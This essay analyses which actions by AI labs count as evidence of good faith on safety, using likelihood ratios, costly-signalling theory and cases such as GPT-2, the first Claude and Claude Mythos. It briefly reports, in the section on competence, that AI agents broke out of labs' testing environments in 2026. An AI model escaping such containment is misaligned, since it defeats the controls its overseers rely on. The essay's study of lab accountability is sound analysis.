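# Which actions by AI labs could count as evidence of good faith on safety

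## What good faith on safety means, and how an action can be evidence of it

AI labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Leaders of several labs have said that the technology could do enormous harm, through misuse or because people lose control of it, and that they take the danger seriously. Outsiders have few direct ways to check whether they mean it, so they have to judge the leaders' intentions from what the labs do, such as signing a pledge, holding back a model or lobbying against a bill.

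People differ widely in how they judge the labs' good faith. Advocates of a halt to AI development mostly distrust the labs. Other sceptics think the labs' talk of danger is hype or a bid for favourable regulation. Many safety researchers work with the labs and give them some credit, and the labs' own staff and defenders give them more. These groups often agree about what a lab did but not about what that shows about its intentions. Probability theory offers some help with this question, as does the study of how rival states try to convince each other of their intentions.

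### Good faith, and what it leaves out

A lab acts in good faith on safety if it means what it says about risk, acts on it even when that puts the lab at a disadvantage, and does not mislead others about risk. People also want other things from labs, and arguments about good faith tend to become arguments about those things.

Good faith is separate from competence. In 2026 AI agents broke out of environments where labs were testing them, and *fighting scope and frame control from the frontier labs*, a post from that year on the forum LessWrong, blames the labs for not following standard cybersecurity measures. That criticism would hold even if everyone involved had meant well. Volkswagen's engineers showed skill without good faith when they wrote software that recognised an emissions test and reduced emissions only while the test lasted. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage cites that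 scandal in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* to show how hard it can be to verify even a car.

Good faith also doesn't require being right about the risk. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, criticizes Anthropic in *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* for worrying too much about future catastrophes and too little about harm from today's systems, such as ordinary chatbot errors. A lab could make that mistake sincerely, or it could believe the danger is remote, say so openly, and be disastrously wrong.

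Trustworthiness is broader still, because it concerns what others can rely on over time. A chief executive may make a sincere promise and then be replaced by someone who never liked it. Patell and Guest (2026) call this the type shift problem in *Demonstrating Restraint*, a paper on how the United States might reassure its rivals about powerful AI. They point out that theories of signalling usually treat a sender's character as fixed, but personnel change, and so do the aims of the people who stay. Conversely, outsiders might safely rely on a lab with cynical leaders if inspectors visited often and the penalties were heavy.

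Brundage's standard, which he calls benignness, mixes several of these qualities. He wants outsiders to have high confidence that a developer will not cause a catastrophe by accident, help others cause one, or let thieves steal its technology and use it to cause one. They should also be confident that it is not planning deliberate harm, and that its statements about risks and about how customers use its systems are complete and accurate. If its plans changed, there should be visible signs early enough for others to act. Complete and accurate statements are the part of this standard closest to good faith. A developer with weak locks on its server room would fail the standard, but that would reveal very little about its honesty.

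### More possibilities than sincere or lying

A lab may simply be sincere. Its leaders believe what they say about the danger, and the belief governs decisions that cost them money.

A lab may also be sincere and go wrong in ways that suit it. People who would profit from believing that their lab ought to be in front can come to believe it. They can pass on reassuring test results more readily than alarming ones, or let a promise slip because they were busy. *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, an article in the business newsletter Stratechery, describes Anthropic in roughly this way. It expresses some sympathy with the cynics who call the company's warnings scaremongering for marketing, but concludes that the company believes them. It argues that this belief excuses one decision after another, and notes drily that the resulting policies happen to be very good for business. It compares Anthropic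 to Apple, which has always presented its self-serving moves as good for users, and was often right.

A harsher view is that a lab talks about safety to win customers, attract recruits, or bring about rules that burden its competitors. Khlaaf takes this view of Anthropic, which she says used a "veneer of safety" to market itself.

A lab can also contain groups that want different things. Stratechery describes OpenAI in the years after ChatGPT's release as at war with itself, a research lab that had accidentally become a consumer technology company. In such a lab, a candid paper by the safety team is good evidence about that team but much weaker evidence about whoever decides on release dates.

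The LessWrong post adds a variant, speculating that the heads of the labs privately believe their own route to superhuman AI is safer than anyone else's. If so, they would see winning the race as a duty, and would have good reason to stay as opaque as possible while appearing slightly more open than they need to be. Such leaders would sincerely fear the technology, but they would still be acting in bad faith because they would be misleading others about it.

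People who consider only whether a lab is "sincere" or "lying" draw conclusions that do not follow. A defender shows that a lab's leaders believe what they say and thinks the matter settled, but this does not make self-serving belief any less likely. A critic shows that a lab broke a promise and calls the promise a lie, though the lab may have forgotten it or changed its mind. Self-serving belief also needs a different remedy from lying. Penalties for false statements might restrain a liar, but they would do little about leaders who have convinced themselves of what they say. Those leaders need people around them who can overrule their judgement.

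### Weighing an action

An action is evidence of sincerity to the extent that a sincere lab was more likely to take it than an insincere one. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the probability of the action if the lab is sincere by its probability if the lab is not. An action with a ratio of 1, however admirable it looks, should not change anyone's opinion of the lab's sincerity.

Suppose, for illustration, that a sincere lab would pause training in a given year with probability 0.3, and that an insincere lab, which might pause for publicity, would do so with probability 0.1. A pause is then three times as likely from a sincere lab as from an insincere one. Suppose also that an observer starts at even odds, as if the lab were drawn at random from 1,000 labs, 500 of them sincere. Over the year, 150 of the sincere labs and 50 of the insincere ones pause. Since 150 of the 200 labs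 that pause are sincere, an observer who sees a pause should raise the probability that the lab is sincere from 0.5 to 0.75. Of the 800 labs that don't pause, 350 are sincere, so an observer who sees no pause should lower that probability from 0.5 to about 0.44.

The fall is smaller than the rise because most sincere labs do not pause either. It is a fall all the same. Weighting each result by how likely it is gives 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.4375 = 0.5, which is where the observer began. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007), gave the general rule the name in his title:

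P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not E) × P(not E)

If a pause would raise someone's confidence that a lab is sincere, the absence of a pause must lower it. Their present confidence has to equal the average of what it would be after each outcome, weighted by how likely each outcome seems to them. Anyone who expects in advance to become more confident on average has therefore made a mistake.

Yudkowsky's example of people breaking the rule comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 described how their accusers reasoned. The accusers took a wicked life as proof of guilt, but they also took a good life as proof, on the grounds that witches pretend to be virtuous. They counted both fear and calm in prison against the accused. In each trial, only one outcome of each pair occurred, so the flaw was hard to see in any single case. Writing down beforehand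 what each outcome would mean is one way to catch it.

The rule still allows a critic to claim that a week's pause just before a product launch makes a lab look worse, and that a year's pause would make it look better. But the critic cannot claim that every possible length of pause, including no pause, is evidence in the same direction.

Observers with different prior beliefs about a lab's good faith can apply the same ratio and reach very different conclusions. The table uses 0.3 and 0.1 as the two probabilities for a pause throughout.

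| Starting belief that the lab is sincere | Chance of seeing a pause | Belief after a pause | Belief after no pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (a cynic) | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| 0.9 (an admirer) | 0.28 | 0.96 | 0.88 |

After seeing a pause, the cynic raises the probability that the lab is sincere from 0.1 to 0.25. In odds, that is a move from 1:9 to 1:3, the same threefold shift that took the even-handed observer to 0.75. The cynic still thinks the lab is probably insincere, and has made no error. Two camps can therefore agree on how strong the evidence is and still disagree about the lab. A second action of the same strength would bring the cynic to even odds, but only if it was independent of the first, which is a hard condition to meet. A lab that pauses and then publishes an essay about the pause has done roughly one thing, and an observer who counts it as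 two will be persuaded too easily.

People also disagree about the ratio itself, and this disagreement is easier to make progress on. Someone who thinks a pause brings so much good publicity that an insincere lab would pause just as often as a sincere one puts the ratio at 1, so a pause should not change their view of the lab's sincerity. Others can check this claim about incentives against what labs have lost by pausing.

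Some real decisions seem to sit close to 1. When Anthropic launched its Fable model in 2026, it announced that it would keep data on all use of the model for 30 days, even for business customers to whom it had previously promised to keep none. It said it needed the records for safety, to stop people from getting round the model's safeguards. Stratechery points out that such data is also extremely valuable for improving models, although Anthropic said it would not train on it. A sincere lab might well adopt this policy, but so might a lab that wanted the data, so the announcement alone does little to distinguish them.

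The ratio also depends on which possibilities an observer is comparing. A lab whose leaders have persuaded themselves that no pause is necessary might be no more likely to pause than a cynical one. If both would pause with probability 0.1, a year without a pause counts slightly against plain sincerity but doesn't help distinguish self-deception from fraud. Internal records would help more with that distinction because they could show whether the leaders told the public what they told each other.

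The LessWrong post ranks possible actions by how hard each would be to explain without assuming good faith. This captures only half of the ratio, the probability that an insincere lab would take the action. The probability that a sincere lab would take it matters just as much when a lab doesn't act. The post's top-ranked action is consistent public support for an American bill to pause AI development within three years, conditional on an international agreement. The post gives a 1% chance that any leading lab will do this within a year. Such support would be striking evidence of good faith, but its absence is nearly worthless as evidence because almost no lab would give it, sincere or not.

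### Talk, and signals that cost something

Economists call a statement cheap talk when it costs the sender nothing, whether or not it is true. *Same Firms, Different Verdicts* (2026), a paper on companies that exaggerate their environmental record, traces the idea of a costly signal to Michael Spence's 1973 work on job markets. To be informative, such a signal must be expensive enough to deter low-quality senders from imitating it. Shutting down a coal boiler can meet that condition, but publishing a net-zero pledge does not, since a heavy polluter can publish one as easily as a clean firm. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) found that most of the pledges AI companies made to the White House gave the public no way to check what the companies had done, so the pledges came close to cheap talk.

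The political scientist Kai Quek, in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), sorts costly signals into four kinds, by whether the sender bears the cost now or later and whether that cost depends on the sender keeping its word. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied these four kinds to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Toner was also on OpenAI's board at the time.

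A sender ties its hands when it arranges to suffer a loss later only if it breaks its word. A lab does this when it publicly promises to test its models for dangerous abilities, because it puts its reputation at risk if it doesn't. The idea goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling. In the introduction to a book on the subject, Dan Reiter (2025) recounts how Schelling proposed in the 1950s that states could make their commitments believable by binding themselves.

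A sunk cost is one that the sender pays at once and cannot get back, whatever it does next. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to keep Claude Mythos Preview from general release and offer it only to selected partners. This decision may be an example, to the extent that Anthropic gave up sales.

Instalment costs are ones the sender incurs later and keeps incurring whatever happens. A lab would incur them if it agreed to let outside evaluators in before every major release, and each evaluation took staff time and delayed the release by weeks. Unlike with sunk costs, the sender may stop incurring them.

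The sender incurs reducible costs immediately but can recover them by keeping its word. Quek gives the example of someone who threatens to move out after a quarrel and has already packed. Leaving now takes less work, so the threat is easier to believe. CSET's example for AI is investment in more interpretable models, whose inner workings people can understand. This fits the definition imperfectly, because a lab could recoup the investment through a better product without keeping any promise. Patell and Guest suggest a closer fit, in which the sender places assets in escrow, gets them back if it honours the commitment and forfeits them otherwise. A lab could do this with money.

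Many of the labs' promises are in their safety frameworks, which are published policies on which dangerous capabilities a lab tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. These frameworks are based on if-then commitments. For example, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) discusses the worry that a future model might greatly increase the number of people able to use catastrophically destructive weapons. If tests show that a model can do this, the lab must have strong enough safeguards in place, including against users who trick the model into answering requests it should refuse.

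A safety framework constrains a lab only to the extent that breaking it has consequences for the lab. Labs write these frameworks themselves and mostly judge their own compliance. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which draws on the group's tracking of changes and violations, reports that labs seem to set aside commitments that conflict with releasing a model. If nobody notices a breach, or nobody minds, the framework becomes more like a promise that a lab could make without intending to keep it.

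Quek also tested how people respond to the four kinds of signal. In December 2017 he asked 1,707 American adults to imagine that Country X was threatening Country Z with war over territory. The threat involved a cost to X of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. Participants rated how likely X was to carry it out, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Does the cost depend on keeping its word? | Rating at no cost | At low cost | At high cost |
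|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Yes | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Sunk costs | At once | No | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Instalment costs | Later | No | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | At once | Yes | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A low-cost signal was more convincing than a costless one for only one of the four kinds, reducible costs. One explanation for the other three, which Quek takes from earlier theory, is that a small gesture draws attention to the larger one the sender chose not to make. In the sunk-cost experiment, 54% of those who read about a costless threat found it credible, which is more than the theory might suggest.

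The participants were judging an imaginary war, and they may respond differently to a company's assurance about its own products. The experiment also measured what persuades people, which may differ from what should persuade them. A signal can convince the public and still have a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning that a lab acting in bad faith is as likely to send it as one acting in good faith.

A signal is informative because sending it would hurt a dishonest sender. Writing about states in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, Yoder (2026) stresses that an honest sender need not suffer at all, as long as a dishonest one would. A pure promise backed by reputation is ideal in that respect, since a sender who means to keep it loses nothing. When the available signals hurt honest senders too, they may not send them. A peaceful state may not disarm because a third party could then attack it,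 and from outside it looks much like an aggressive state. Similarly, a sincere lab has a reason not to pause if it believes a more careless rival would overtake it, which is one argument for putting the probability in the worked example no higher than 0.3.

Good conduct under pressure is also a poor guide to conduct without it. Yoder writes that American observers in the early 2000s could not infer China's intentions from its cooperation, because even a China with hostile aims would have cooperated while it was growing. Patell and Guest make a similar point about money: if powerful AI brings enormous economic growth, sums that look like a real sacrifice today may later seem trivial. A young lab that needs recruits, investors and patient regulators has good reason to behave well, whatever its leaders want. The same behaviour would be stronger evidence of good faith from a lab that no longer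 needed any of them. The comparison with states is imperfect, because a government can hold a lab to its promises, while no court can do that to a superpower.

Brundage would rather check labs' safety claims than rely on sacrifice as evidence of good faith. But he sees an obstacle, because the information needed to show that a lab is harmless may expose trade secrets, customers' privacy or security weaknesses. He suggests that neutral auditors could vouch for a claim without publishing all the evidence behind it, and that a legal duty to disclose would spare any one lab the commercial risk of going first. He is somewhat encouraged by arms control, where adversaries found ways to inspect each other's nuclear weapons facilities. He also proposes a worldwide system of rewards for whistleblowers who expose false claims, modelled on the bounties that the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays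 for reports of financial fraud. Lying would then be riskier for a lab the more employees knew the truth, and a safety claim would be stronger evidence if any of those employees could collect a reward for exposing it as false.

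## Criticism that no action could answer: releasing a model and holding it back

Spee's witch-hunters took both a wicked life and a good one as proof of guilt. Defenders of the AI labs sometimes complain that critics do something similar, calling a lab reckless when it releases a powerful model and calling its warning about the danger an advertisement when it holds one back. If the same person made both criticisms, no decision about a release could count in a lab's favour. OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019, and Anthropic held back its first Claude model in 2022 and Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. Readers can check what the lab gave up in each case and who objected to what.

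### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue almost any opening with several coherent paragraphs. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) said the company would not release the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). OpenAI feared people would use the model to impersonate others or mass-produce fake news and spam, so it released a much smaller version instead. It called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that some other researchers could reproduce the model.

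By May, OpenAI had replaced its refusal with a staged release. It would publish larger and larger versions, with time in between to look for misuse, while selected partners studied the largest ones. In August, OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* said the full model would come out in a few months unless a partner's findings, or malicious use of the version just released, changed the plan. OpenAI released the full model in November. Its *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported no strong evidence of misuse so far, although researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda.

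The delay cost OpenAI little money, because the alternative was to give the model away, as AI researchers usually did at the time. But OpenAI did lose some goodwill. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described a largely negative reaction from academics who study language processing, including claims that OpenAI's only reason for secrecy was to generate media hype. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) used the phrase "publicity stunt" and described a research community divided over the decision.

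Many of the objections had nothing to do with motive. In VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI's controversial model is a potential threat to society*, Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at the chipmaker Nvidia, called the approach counterproductive, arguing that it hurt students and researchers with few resources and did little to stop malicious people from building a copy. The digital rights group EFF complained that OpenAI had published a bullet-point list of general risks instead of a rigorous assessment, and asked it to give academics the full model. Vanya Cohen, who had built an open copy of GPT-2, told MIT Technology Review that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed copying, because such models were the best tools for detecting their own output.

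Someone could hold these views and still believe that OpenAI was sincere. Howard estimated that rebuilding the model would cost roughly $100,000. The delay would therefore give people at least a couple of months to prepare, but it would not stop a foreign government that wanted to run a disinformation campaign. He ended by saying he did not know whether OpenAI should release the model.

*Our principles* (Altman, 2026) calls the fear about GPT-2 "a misplaced worry", though it credits that fear with leading OpenAI to its policy of releasing models in steps so that society can adjust. The mistake reflects on OpenAI's judgement in 2019 much more than on its sincerity. The episode is weak evidence of good faith mainly because OpenAI gave up little by withholding the model. A lab that wanted attention could have done the same almost as easily as a worried one, so the likelihood ratio can't be far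 above 1. OpenAI's later conduct raises the ratio a little. In August 2019 the company said what would change its plan, and it published results that undercut its own alarm. In one survey, readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next smaller version.

### The first Claude

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says the company trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. By March 2023 it had begun to deploy Claude because, it said, the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. The document also says Anthropic generally doesn't publish work on making models more capable, to avoid speeding up progress. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, put the reason more bluntly on a podcast that NDTV reported on in February 2026, saying Anthropic had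 worried about starting an arms race that would leave too little time to build the systems safely.

Amodei called the decision "very commercially expensive" and said Anthropic had probably lost the lead in consumer AI because of it. He has an interest in saying so, and nobody can know whether an earlier Claude would have matched the success of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022. Anthropic's sincerity should be judged by the loss it expected in the spring of 2022, before ChatGPT's popularity made the demand for chatbots clear, and that may have been much smaller than the eventual loss. Even so, Anthropic kept a potential product off the market for most of a year, which is more than OpenAI gave up with GPT-2.

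The CSET report on costly signals used this delay as an example of an instalment cost, because Anthropic gave up revenue for as long as it waited. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the report, has since given similar credit to Anthropic's main rival. She called OpenAI's August 2026 pause a positive sign, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

Some people objected when the delay ended. In a LessWrong discussion of *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, one commenter recalled an employee saying that Anthropic wanted to stay near the front of the field but not at the very front, to avoid accelerating a race. The commenter found that strategy plausibly reasonable, but thought Claude seemed to have been released while it was ahead of anything the public could use, and feared that Anthropic and OpenAI were speeding up AI by racing each other. Anthropic described the gap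 only as smaller, so Claude could still have been ahead when it was released.

A race did begin after ChatGPT was released, so Anthropic's fear of one was reasonable. But holding back its own model could only delay the race, because another company could start it. Amodei himself estimates that the world probably gained a few months.

### Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that, by the company's account, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. Anthropic gave access to partners such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could repair important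 software before attackers had similar tools. It did not plan to make the model generally available, but hoped to offer models of the same class widely once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs.

Anthropic gave up general sales of the model and promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The sacrifice was probably smaller than those figures suggest, since credits usually cost a company less than their face value. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens. Several partners were also among the largest customers an AI company could have, so an insincere lab might have seen the programme as a good sales trial.

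Critics soon said something similar. *Anthropic's Mythos and the PR battle over AI risk* quotes Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who called the announcement "a marketing post with purposely vague language" and wondered whether Anthropic was seeking investment without scrutiny. index.vn's *Sam Altman criticizes Anthropic's Claude Mythos marketing as fear-based* reports that Altman spoke of "fear-based marketing" and said it helped people who wanted to keep AI in few hands. In *Anthropic's new Mythos model*, Ingram collects broader versions of the charge. David Sacks, an investor who has advised the White House on AI, accused Anthropic of fear-mongering to win regulation that suited it. The Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine, using Altman as his example, called such warnings "business negging", after the practice of making negative remarks to attract someone's interest.

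The computer scientist Cal Newport argued in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?* that Mythos continued an existing trend. He considered its score of 83.1% on a well-known cybersecurity test, up from 66.6% for Anthropic's previous best model, solid progress but not a leap. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, found the risks credible and thought giving trusted security teams extra time was worth the delay.

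Later events make it hard to argue that Anthropic invented the capability. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 2 June. The count comes from the company whose claims are in doubt, but other organizations did some of the work. In the Washington Examiner's *Security expert*, where a critic dismissed the warnings as hype, Anthropic pointed out that Mozilla had fixed 271 problems in its Firefox browser while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with the previous model. Criminals and suspected state-backed groups also used Claude models in real cyber operations that year, according to Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026). This evidence doesn't establish how much more harm a general release of Mythos would have done. Newport could be right that progress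 was gradual, and Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

Anthropic's next actions are more awkward for it. On 2 June it wrote that, to its knowledge, no AI developer yet had safeguards strong enough for general access to Mythos-level capabilities. A week later it launched Claude Fable 5 to the public. The US government forced Fable 5 offline on 12 June, and FutureSearch (2026) reports that access returned on 1 July in exchange for a new safety classifier, a program that screens for dangerous use. In *Anthropic's AI safety paradox*, Stan (2026) wrote of this sequence that Anthropic had withheld its most powerful model and then "released that model anyway".

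A more charitable account is that Fable 5 gave the public most of the model without the abilities that had caused the alarm, much as Anthropic had proposed in April. This assumes that Fable 5 worked in the same way as the later Fable 5.1. An unofficial guide, mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, says that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable declines the riskiest requests about cybersecurity and biology or passes them to other Claude models, while Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page describes Mythos 5.1 as open only to a small set of vetted organisations. Critics can still ask whether the safeguards were good enough on launch day. Security researchers could help to answer that by attacking the safeguards, so this criticism is more productive than guessing at the motive for the April announcement.

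### Whether anyone condemned both choices

Anandkumar, Cohen and EFF wanted OpenAI to share more, while the LessWrong commenter wanted Anthropic to share less, or at least later. If a lab hears from both groups, one or the other will criticize it whether it releases a model or holds it back, but neither group has contradicted itself. Altman's position is also consistent, though convenient for him as a competitor of Anthropic. He accused Anthropic of marketing by fear, said that OpenAI would "err on the side of larger releases", and regards his own company's caution over GPT-2 as a mistake.

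None of these critics treated both release and restraint as signs of bad faith. Khlaaf comes closest. She attacked the Mythos announcement and also accused Anthropic of dropping its "veneer of safety" when it weakened its safety policy earlier in 2026. But her complaint about Mythos was that Anthropic had obscured the evidence, which is close to what EFF said about GPT-2. A lab can answer that complaint by letting outsiders check its claims. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a hostile review of the company's record on techtrenches.dev, declines to call the warnings marketing, arguing that a timeline can't show what people intended.

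A critic can't consistently treat both releasing a model and holding the same model back as evidence of bad faith. If releasing it is evidence of bad faith, sincere labs must be less likely to release it than insincere ones. Say 30% of sincere labs and 60% of insincere labs would release it. Then 70% of sincere labs and 40% of insincere labs would hold it back, so holding it back is evidence of good faith, by a ratio of 7 to 4. Other percentages would change the ratio, but holding back would still be evidence of good faith as long as sincere labs were less likely to release the model.

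Real decisions usually have more than two possible outcomes, which leaves critics more room. Here is a set of beliefs that somebody could reasonably hold, with invented numbers and even odds at the start:

| What the lab does | Chance if sincere | Chance if insincere | Belief in sincerity afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases the model with few safeguards | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| Holds it back with loud warnings and little evidence | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.33 |
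| Holds it back and lets outsiders check the danger | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.80 |
| Releases it after outside testers approve | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.75 |

A critic with these beliefs could consistently condemn one lab for releasing a model and another for holding one back. Weighted by how likely each outcome is, the four final beliefs average 0.5, as they should. The critic would be inconsistent only if they lowered their opinion of the lab in every row. It is therefore worth asking a critic who dislikes both releasing and holding back what the lab could have done with the same model to raise their opinion of it.

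### Explanations that can absorb anything

The philosopher Karl Popper came across a similar problem with Alfred Adler's psychology in Vienna after the First World War. Adler explained behaviour by feelings of inferiority. Popper later pointed out that this could explain both a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and a man who risks his life to save the child. The first man needed to prove to himself that he dared to commit a crime, and the second that he dared to attempt a rescue. Popper thought the theory was unscientific because no possible observation could count against it, although Adler's admirers saw this as a strength. The belief that labs are always selling something has the same defect if its holders explain each release as greed and each decision to hold a model back as advertising.

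In practice it's hard to say when a theory has failed. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment never tests one hypothesis alone, because scientists need other assumptions to derive a prediction from it. When the prediction fails, they can blame one of those assumptions instead. In 1951 W. V. Quine extended the argument to knowledge in general, writing that "any statement can be held true come what may" if people make drastic enough changes elsewhere. Sometimes such changes are right. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling Uranus off course. In 1846 they found that planet, Neptune. They proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain why Mercury strayed from its predicted path, but Vulcan did not exist.

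The theory that Anthropic's leaders don't believe their own warnings also predicts nothing about Mythos without a further assumption. Combined with the assumption that general sales pay best, it predicts a release. When Anthropic held the model back, a critic could keep the theory by assuming instead that a frightening reputation pays better. That assumption might be true, but adopting it does not turn restraint into evidence against sincerity, as a count of imaginary labs shows.

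Suppose that 500 of 1,000 labs are sincere. Of the rest, 100 are "scare-sellers" that think a scare is worth more than early sales, and 400 just want to sell the model. If 300 of the sincere labs, 80 of the scare-sellers and 20 of the labs that just want to sell hold a model back, scare-sellers make up 20% of the labs that held back, compared with 10% of all labs. A critic who suspected a publicity campaign is right to suspect it more than before. But a critic who considers only that explanation will miss a larger change, because the probability of sincerity has risen by 25 percentage points, from 50% to 75%. Both probabilities can rise because the share of labs that just want to sell falls from 40% to 5%.

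Imre Lakatos, a younger colleague of Popper's, proposed in 1970 judging such rescues by what they lead to. A rescue is progressive if it makes new predictions and at least some of them come true, as happened with Neptune. A research programme is degenerating when its supporters keep adding assumptions only to accommodate what has already happened. Lakatos did not think it irrational to stick with a degenerating programme for a while, provided its supporters were honest about how it was doing.

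By this standard, the marketing explanation of Mythos did well at first because it made predictions. If Anthropic had made up the danger, its partners should have found little, and Mozilla's 271 repairs are evidence against that. A critic could instead adopt Newport's view that the model was real but unremarkable, which predicts that rivals will match Mythos soon and that their models will cause no great surge in attacks. A critic might also have predicted that Anthropic would open Mythos to everyone once it had gained enough publicity, and could have checked this against the company's continued restrictions on Mythos 5.1. The explanation would start to degenerate if its supporters responded to each failed prediction by proposing a new hidden motive, without ever saying what they expected next.

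### Objections that survive

Critics can remain unconvinced without explaining everything away. They can say the action was weak evidence, which is fair about GPT-2 and arguable about Mythos, given what Anthropic stood to gain from its partners. Or, like the cynic who sees a lab pause, they can accept that the evidence is good and still think the lab is probably insincere, because they started with a low prior on its sincerity. They should explain that prior, perhaps by pointing to the record of companies in other dangerous industries.

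Many advocates of a halt have a different objection, which is that building ever more capable AI is intolerably dangerous even when sincere people do it. In their view, keeping one model from the public while training its successor leaves most of that danger in place. No decision about a release could answer this objection, but it is falsifiable because it concerns the technology. Better methods of controlling AI, or good evidence that the danger is small, would count against it.

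The charge that Anthropic's founders are "moderate accelerationists" is mostly an objection of this kind. Critics say that members of the founding group scaled up GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI, published results that encouraged others to follow, and then started a competitor, each time citing safety as the reason. The outline is not in dispute. Amodei's name is on OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2, and Anthropic says that several of its founders worked out scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and training, and that the same team led the training of GPT-3. The critics conclude that scaling up the models and founding a competitor each brought dangerous AI so much closer that no later action could compensate.

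This is a claim about consequences, so facts could count against it, even though it sounds like a refusal to consider evidence. It depends heavily on what other companies would have done. If Google's records showed that it was about to train something like GPT-3 anyway, the founders sped up AI development by perhaps a few months, and a delay like that of the first Claude might make up for much of that. If everyone else would have waited for years, a delay of a few months would hardly matter. The claim also depends on how valuable Anthropic's safety research is, and these critics think its value is far too small to justify the speed-up.

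The claim that nothing could compensate for the harm becomes unfalsifiable only if it turns into a claim about motive, that nothing could be evidence of sincerity. Delaying the first Claude may have made up for very little of the harm and still be evidence about the people who chose to do it. Someone who accepts the whole argument about consequences still has to ask how likely insincere founders would have been to keep Claude off the market in 2022.

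## Defences that no action could embarrass: the argument over Anthropic's record

A lab's supporters can also hold beliefs that nothing the lab does could count against. They may think that every broken promise had a good reason that outsiders have not heard, and that every step forward in the race was better than leaving that step to a worse company. Both defences came up in an argument about Anthropic that began in November 2025 with a long post by Mikhail Samin, who runs two small non-profits concerned with AI governance. Writing mainly for the company's employees and people thinking of joining them, he argued that Anthropic was untrustworthy and would remain so unless its governance changed.

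### The charges and their evidence

The evidence for the main charges varies a good deal in quality.

| Charge | Evidence offered | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic led investors and others to believe it would not push forward the frontier of AI capability | Accounts of conversations with Amodei | Recollection |
| It promised to act as if AI might prove impossible to control, and has not done so | A 2023 document and Amodei's later remarks | Public statements, but the conflict between them is a matter of interpretation |
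| It weakened its safety framework without announcing every change | Successive versions of the framework | Documents |
| It had some departing employees promise not to criticise it, and to keep that promise secret | Statements by a co-founder and by a person who had signed | Public admissions, with a dispute over how clear the terms were |
| It tried to weaken California's AI safety bill SB 1047, and then to kill it | Its letters about the bill, and unnamed sources | Documents for the changes it requested, mostly inference and unnamed sources for the intent to kill |

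Samin also objected to a co-founder's claim that New York's RAISE Act endangered smaller companies, and to the company's pursuit of money from Gulf states. He also thought the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of Anthropic's directors, was weak.

He kept many of his sources anonymous to protect them, and said he had seen supporting documents in some cases. Readers can hardly check such claims. One was that an Anthropic co-founder had pressed a congressman in December 2024 for a federal law overriding state AI laws. A commenter replied that the congressman might already have wanted such a law, in which case the two men could have been discussing the congressman's own plans.

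A public promise can also be hard to check. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that AI safety might prove unsolvable. If so, it said, it would gather evidence of the danger and "sound the alarm", and it would act as if the problem might be unsolvable until it had sufficient evidence otherwise. But it also warned that the worst cases might look harmless until very powerful systems existed. In the discussion of *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, an Anthropic researcher said that opinion inside the company averaged out to roughly equal odds across the easy, intermediate and hopeless cases, and that the main goal for the hopeless ones was just to recognise them.

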